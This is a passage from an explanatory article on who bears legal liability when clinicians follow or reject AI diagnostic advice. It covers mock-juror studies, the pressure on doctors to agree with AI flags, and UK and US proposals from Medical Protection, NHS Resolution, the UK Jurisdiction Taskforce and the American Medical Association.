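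Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the brain bleed case with three different radiology reports. The first would omit the AI's flag, the second would read "AI flag reviewed, clinical judgment exercised," and the third would include the radiologist's reason, that the bright area was a calcium deposit already visible on a scan from 2023. If the second report protected the radiologist as well as the third, hospitals would have an incentive to encourage stock phrases that don't help the next clinician.

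### The incentive to agree with AI

A physician who hears about these experiments may conclude that agreeing with the AI is safer. Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then have follow-up scans they may not need, which bring anxiety and expense.

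The sepsis flag shows why this incentive is strong. Out of 100 flags, about 12 would be correct. A physician who gives antibiotics after every flag treats about 88 patients unnecessarily, but most of them will have no serious injury and no reason to sue. A physician who examines everyone and correctly withholds antibiotics from those 88, but also withholds them from one of the 12 who need them, does far better overall. But that one patient is badly injured and has a case that looks strong, because the physician rejected a correct flag.

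The experiments probably overstate the incentive to agree with the AI, however, because the patient was harmed in every version. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that a physician's real risk also depends on how likely harm is. Rejecting bad advice prevents injuries, and uninjured patients rarely have a claim. The pressure to agree should therefore be greatest when the physician is unsure. It should also be greater when the AI recommends standard care, since participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. Agreeing with the AI does not guarantee protection from liability either, because half of the participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

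Hospitals can reduce the pressure by measuring how often the tool is wrong and keeping those figures for use in court. They can also save first assessments in high-risk cases. Telling physicians to use their own judgment will achieve less if a correct flag is the most damaging evidence against them.

### Who should bear the liability

Doctors' organizations think physicians carry too much of this risk. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Medical Protection's complaint that a doctor who rejects good AI advice may face allegations of negligence, while one who follows bad advice may become a "liability sink," the obvious target for a claim over a system the doctor did not build and may barely understand. In a *Guardian* report reproduced by Patient Safety Learning (2026), Medical Protection warns that a doctor could be "wholly liable" if an AI tool wrongly recommends a higher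 dose of warfarin and the patient bleeds and needs surgery.

The complaint rests partly on a gap in product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence. In England, this law comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which fits pure software poorly. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product but a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

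SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce considers existing law largely adequate, because contract, negligence and other established rules can provide remedies without a special liability regime for AI. Phillips adds that negligence is flexible enough to divide blame among a developer that exaggerated a tool's accuracy, a hospital that bought it without testing it, and a doctor who misused it.

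These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Taskforce is mainly concerned with whether an injured person can recover compensation, and Medical Protection with who ends up paying it. A patient could receive full compensation from a doctor or hospital while the developer paid nothing.

For doctors employed by the NHS, "wholly liable" also overstates the financial risk. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating organization far more often than the developer, and its schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care. According to Clyde & Co, an NHS trust (the body that runs a hospital) has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming defective software. The trust may be able to recover money from the developer under its contract or through a 1978 law on sharing liability. The doctor may still have to defend her decision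 to her regulator and live with an allegation of negligence. The complaint is stronger for doctors who pay for their own cover.

The American Medical Association wants more direct protection for doctors. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The disclosure requirement is easier to defend than the shield, because it would give physicians and juries the kind of error rates that changed mock jurors' minds. A broad shield could leave a patient without a remedy if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and it could weaken a physician's incentive to check the output. California's vetoed AB 2575 was narrower. It would have stopped developers and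 hospitals from escaping liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override the AI.

Phillips's main criticism of relying on negligence is that its results are still unpredictable. Doctors, hospitals and developers will not know what standard they have to meet until courts have decided some cases. Berz suggests that if working out who caused AI-related harm consistently proves impractical, lawmakers could divide liability in proportion to each party's contribution, or compensate patients in certain fields without requiring proof of fault.
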